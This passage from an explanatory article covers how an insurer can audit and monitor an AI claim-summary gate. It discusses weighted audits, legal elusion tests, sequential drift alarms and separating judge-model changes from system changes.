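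The insurer, by contrast, can estimate how many errors a looser gate would add, because staff have already checked the summaries it would newly accept. But if a stricter gate would send another 1,000 summaries to review, the insurer can't tell from its existing labels how many more errors that gate would catch, and the number could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000.

### Auditing accepted outputs

The operator can check this by auditing a random sample of accepted outputs. If people check 300 of the 7,000 accepted summaries and find nine wrong, each audited summary represents 7,000 / 300 = 23.3 summaries, so about 210 of the accepted summaries are wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted summaries is 1.6% to 5.6%, or about 110 to 390 errors.

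The insurer needs the same weight to calculate the gate's catch rate. If the reviewed summaries contained 590 errors and the nine errors from the audit are weighted up to 210, the catch rate is 590 / 800, or 74%. Without the weight, it would be 590 / 599, or 98%.

If the insurer audits some claim types more heavily, each type needs its own weight, as in any stratified sample.

| Claim type | Accepted | Audited | Summaries each one stands for | Wrong in audit | Estimated errors |
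|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 6,000 | 200 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Home | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| All | 7,000 | 300 | – | 15 | 210 |

Weighting can't make an audit reliable if the sample is too small. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding two missed cases instead of one lowers the corrected catch rate from 87% to 77%. They also discuss a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because it found no missed cases. Finding one would have reduced the rate to 70%. If the insurer audited only 30 accepted summaries, it would have a 40% chance of finding no errors and concluding that its gate catches everything. Finding one error would put the estimated catch rate at 72%, and finding two would put it at 56%.

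Every accepted summary must also have some chance of being audited. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as an assumption that the usual corrections share. If an insurer exempts summaries with very high confidence from audits, it will never learn about the errors in them.

Auditors shouldn't choose the summaries themselves. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of patients with a given test result who are ill stays unbiased if that result alone determines who is checked, but becomes biased if other information about the patients also influences the choice. The accepted error rate is the same kind of figure, so it will be wrong if auditors skip long claim files or add summaries that customers complained about.

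The audit needs more careful checking than ordinary review, because staff who catch 80% of errors would find about seven of the nine, and the insurer would estimate 170 errors instead of 210. Staff might find even fewer because people miss more errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers use the same kind of audit in lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents and often finds them with search terms. In an elusion test, lawyers take a random sample of the documents the search did not return (the null set) and measure the share that is relevant. This share, the elusion rate, corresponds to the insurer's accepted error rate.

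Favro ruled on one such test in July 2023 as the court-appointed special master, an outside expert, in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*. Deal Genius had searched its emails and produced 54 documents. It then checked 2,397 documents from the null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. By the time of the ruling the null set held 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained, roughly ten times the number produced. Because the estimate is based on only two relevant documents, its 95% interval runs from about 150 to 2,000.

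Favro gives 2% as an example benchmark below which the parties might agree to stop searching. In a null set of this size, that benchmark could leave more than 13,000 relevant documents unfound. He decided that the low rate might be misleading and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that matched a new search term.

One of his reasons was that an earlier additional term had found 28 relevant documents, none of which were in the sample. That is weak evidence against the sample, because it had only about an 11% chance of including any of them. His other, stronger reason was that Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, including emails from outside the relevant period. These irrelevant emails lowered the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed. If the insurer began sending thousands of trivial claims through the gate, its accepted error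 rate would fall in the same way, so it should also track the estimated number of errors and the catch rate.

An audit of only the unreviewed outputs doesn't show which errors reviewers missed in the outputs they read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives a hypothetical example with five million documents. A sample of only the unread documents suggests that the review found 76% of the relevant ones. The estimate falls to around 40% when the sample also includes documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected. The insurer likewise needs a blind second review of the summaries its staff have approved.

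### What changes after launch

The error rate among accepted outputs can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose 1.5% of accepted motor summaries and 12% of accepted home summaries are wrong, as in the audit above. If a stormy month doubles the share of home claims among accepted summaries from one in seven to two in seven, the overall error rate rises from 3% to 4.5%.

The provider may replace the model behind the same service name, or the insurer may edit its prompt. Either change can alter the errors and the confidence scores, so the old threshold may accept a different set of summaries. The judge is usually a model too and can change in the same ways. Reviewers get busier, leave, or begin to trust the model more.

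The insurer can track coverage every day without labeling any summaries. With 10,000 summaries a month, chance alone will rarely move the monthly figure by more than about one percentage point, so a rise from 70% to 75% means something has changed. The model's stated confidence may have risen, or the new claims may be easier, so the insurer needs an audit to find out whether more errors are passing. Steady coverage doesn't prove that the policy still works, because a model can make more errors without its stated confidence falling.

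A 2021 review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9% had a plan for monitoring after deployment (cited in Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026, *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*).

### How quickly does an audit detect a change?

Suppose the insurer audits 300 accepted summaries a month and sounds an alarm if at least 15 are wrong. If the true error rate is still 3%, the audit will find nine errors on average and the alarm will sound in about 4% of months. The table also shows a rule that requires at least 18 errors to sound the alarm.

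| True accepted error rate | Chance of an alarm at 15 errors | Chance of an alarm at 18 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 22% | 6% |
| 5% | 54% | 25% |
| 6% | 80% | 53% |

A 4% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to a 38% chance of at least one in a year. With the alarm at 18 errors, the yearly chance is only about 5%, but the insurer is much less likely to notice a real doubling of the error rate in the first month. If false alarms take little work to investigate, setting the alarm at 15 errors is the better choice. After an alarm, the insurer can immediately audit another 300 summaries. If nothing has changed, the chance of a second alarm is only 4%.

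Smaller audits are much less likely to detect an increase in errors. With 100 audited outputs a month and an alarm at seven errors, the chance of a false alarm is 3%, but the chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate is only 39%.

A month without an alarm doesn't show that the gate meets its target. At a true error rate of 5%, the 15-error alarm stays silent nearly half the time. If the error rate doubled for accepted home summaries alone, from 12% to 24%, the overall rate would rise to 4.7%, and the alarm would sound a little less than half the time.

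### Checking every week

Testing more often makes false alarms more likely, unless the test accounts for the repetition. If the insurer tested each week's audits separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a monitor that repeated an ordinary test after every new observation. The monitor raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, and in 67% of such runs on a second dataset.

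A sequential test lets the insurer look after every audit. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the accepted error rate is still 3%. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each audited summary:

- by 0.06 / 0.03 = 2 if the summary is wrong
- by 0.94 / 0.97 = 0.969 if it is right

Each factor is how much more likely the result is at an error rate of 6% than at 3%. If the true rate is 3%, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.03 × 2 + 0.97 × 0.969 = 1. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then implies that an alarm set at a stake of 20 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever going off, however often the insurer looks. Six errors in the first 40 audits would take the stake to 22 and set off the alarm.

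If the true error rate is 6% from the start, the alarm sounds after about 270 audits on average. A later rise takes longer to detect because the stake shrinks while the error rate is acceptable. After 300 audits with nine errors, for example, the stake is only about 0.05.

To avoid this, the insurer can start a new test each month, keep the old ones running and raise the alarm level to 240. Each of the year's 12 tests then has at most a 1 in 240 chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm that year is at most 5%. If the error rate doubles at the start of a month, the new test takes about 475 audits, or roughly seven weeks, to detect it, which is about as long as the monthly rule with 18 errors takes on average. The sequential test has a clearer advantage for large changes. If the rate jumps to 12%, it raises an alarm after about 100 audits, or ten days, while the monthly rule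 can't raise one until the end of the month.

### Did the system or the judge change?

Many organisations use a judge to monitor quality between human audits. If the judge's scores fall, either the outputs have got worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's method distinguishes these two cases with anchors, a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated. The current judge repeatedly re-scores the anchors, and a sequential test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human ratings has changed. The deployed system can't affect the anchors, so a change in the gap means the judge has changed.

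A second sequential test monitors the scores of new outputs. If it raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further outputs. If the anchor test also raises an alarm in that time, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system. The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, which may trigger the second test before the anchor test.

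Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries of online posts. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and any change came after the first 300. The judge scored 30% of the new outputs and re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five. The table shows how many of the 60 runs ended with the right verdict. The waiting period was 300 outputs in the rows with a stricter prompt.

| What changed | Right verdict, assistant answers | Right verdict, summaries |
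|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 58 |
| System got worse on one topic | 41 | 56 |
| More lenient judge | 60 | 50 |
| Judge with a stricter prompt | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse system | 53 | 60 |

The method rarely reported a worse system when only the judge had changed. Its greater weakness was missing real declines, which happened in 17 of 60 runs with assistant answers. In the last row, the correct verdict is "judge" by design, so the operator learns of the system's decline only after recalibrating the judge.

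The method's reliability depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 50 anchors, one of which was re-scored for every 20 outputs, the method detected the more lenient judge in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. In another test with this slower schedule and a shorter waiting period, for assistant answers, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the system.

The lenient judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li calls this a silent version change, but the two models belong to different product lines, and an ordinary update might be harder to detect. A more lenient judge also can't set off an alarm for falling scores, which is part of the reason the method never attributed the change to the system.

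Li also found that a monitor pooling all topics never detected a mild decline in one topic, while separate monitors for each topic could. An insurer should therefore monitor its main claim types separately, although each extra monitor needs a stricter alarm level to limit false alarms.

The insurer can use its 400 human-labelled summaries as anchors. Its judge originally flagged 20 of the 368 correct ones. If it now flags 37 of the same summaries, the judge has changed, whether or not the model has changed too. People must still audit new summaries, because neither the anchors nor the judge's scores will reveal a new kind of error that the judge can't recognise.

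### Auditing the doubtful outputs more often

Brawand and colleagues, at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, propose a way to get more precision from a monitoring budget. Their method combines prediction-powered inference with active labelling, and it also chooses which of several predictors to run on each output. An output without a human label counts as its predicted value. One with a label counts as

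prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being labelled

Suppose a summary has a predicted error probability of 10% and a 20% chance of an audit. If the summary is wrong, it counts as 0.10 + 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.6 errors when people audit it and 0.1 errors when they don't. The average is 0.20 × 4.6 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 1, which is correct for one wrong summary.

In three healthcare tests, the method's confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those from similar methods with a single predictor, at the budgets where the choice of predictor mattered. The 40% reduction came from the test on predicting thyroid disease. In the two tests on AI-written hospital text, the intervals were about 10% and 15% narrower, roughly what 23% and 38% more labels would achieve. In one of those two tests, the advantage disappeared at larger budgets. The comparison doesn't show how much the method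 gains over a plain random audit.

The method's main limitation is that it relies on earlier labels to estimate which outputs are uncertain. Brawand and colleagues warn that these estimates can become outdated when the inputs, the model or its users change. The error-rate estimate would still be unbiased, but it could become very imprecise if the new errors occur in outputs rated as safe. Brawand and colleagues suggest recalibrating regularly on fresh labels. A plain random audit within each claim type is a better way for the insurer to detect unexpected changes.

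### New threshold or new labels?

A new threshold doesn't always require new labels, and some changes need only a rerun of the judge on stored outputs.

| What changed | Labels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review or an error | Existing labels | Recalculate |
| Mix of familiar claim types | Reweight existing labels, then confirm with an audit | Recalculate |
| New type of claim | New labels for that type | Review all such claims until a threshold passes a test |
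| Model or prompt | New labels on the new outputs | Choose and test again |
| Judge used only for measurement | Rerun the judge on stored labelled outputs | Keep |
| Verifier or other routing signal | Rerun it on stored labelled outputs to choose a threshold, then label a fresh sample to test it | Choose and test again |
| Reviewers | Measure their catch rate again | Recalculate |
| Definition of an error | Relabel stored outputs | Choose and test again |

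If a change in costs favours a stricter gate, the insurer may already have tested a suitable threshold. In the fixed-order example, the thresholds that accepted 500, 600 and 700 summaries all passed, so the insurer can switch to either of the two stricter ones without new labels, but a looser threshold would need a new test.

If reviewers start to correct fewer errors, the review threshold may need to rise or fall, depending on the insurer's goal. Suppose they correct only 50% of errors instead of 80%. A $2 review that might prevent a $50 loss is then worthwhile only when the probability of error is above 8%, up from 5%. The insurer should therefore review fewer summaries if it wants to minimise costs, but it would have to review all of them to keep the residual error rate at 4%.

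A new model version takes the most work to check, because labels on the old version's outputs don't measure the new version's error rate. Chatrath and colleagues treat a test result as valid only for the agent, workflow and review policy tested, under stated assumptions. If the provider allows it, the insurer should keep using the old version while it runs the new one on the same claim files and has people label the new outputs. If the provider forces the change, staff should review every summary until a new threshold passes the test.

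When nothing appears to have changed, the insurer can use its monthly audits to recheck the existing threshold. Nine errors in 300 audits give a 95% upper bound of about 5.2% on the error rate, slightly too high to support a 5% target. Over three months at the same rate, 27 errors in 900 audits give a bound of about 4.1%. The insurer can therefore retest its 5% target every quarter without collecting extra labels.
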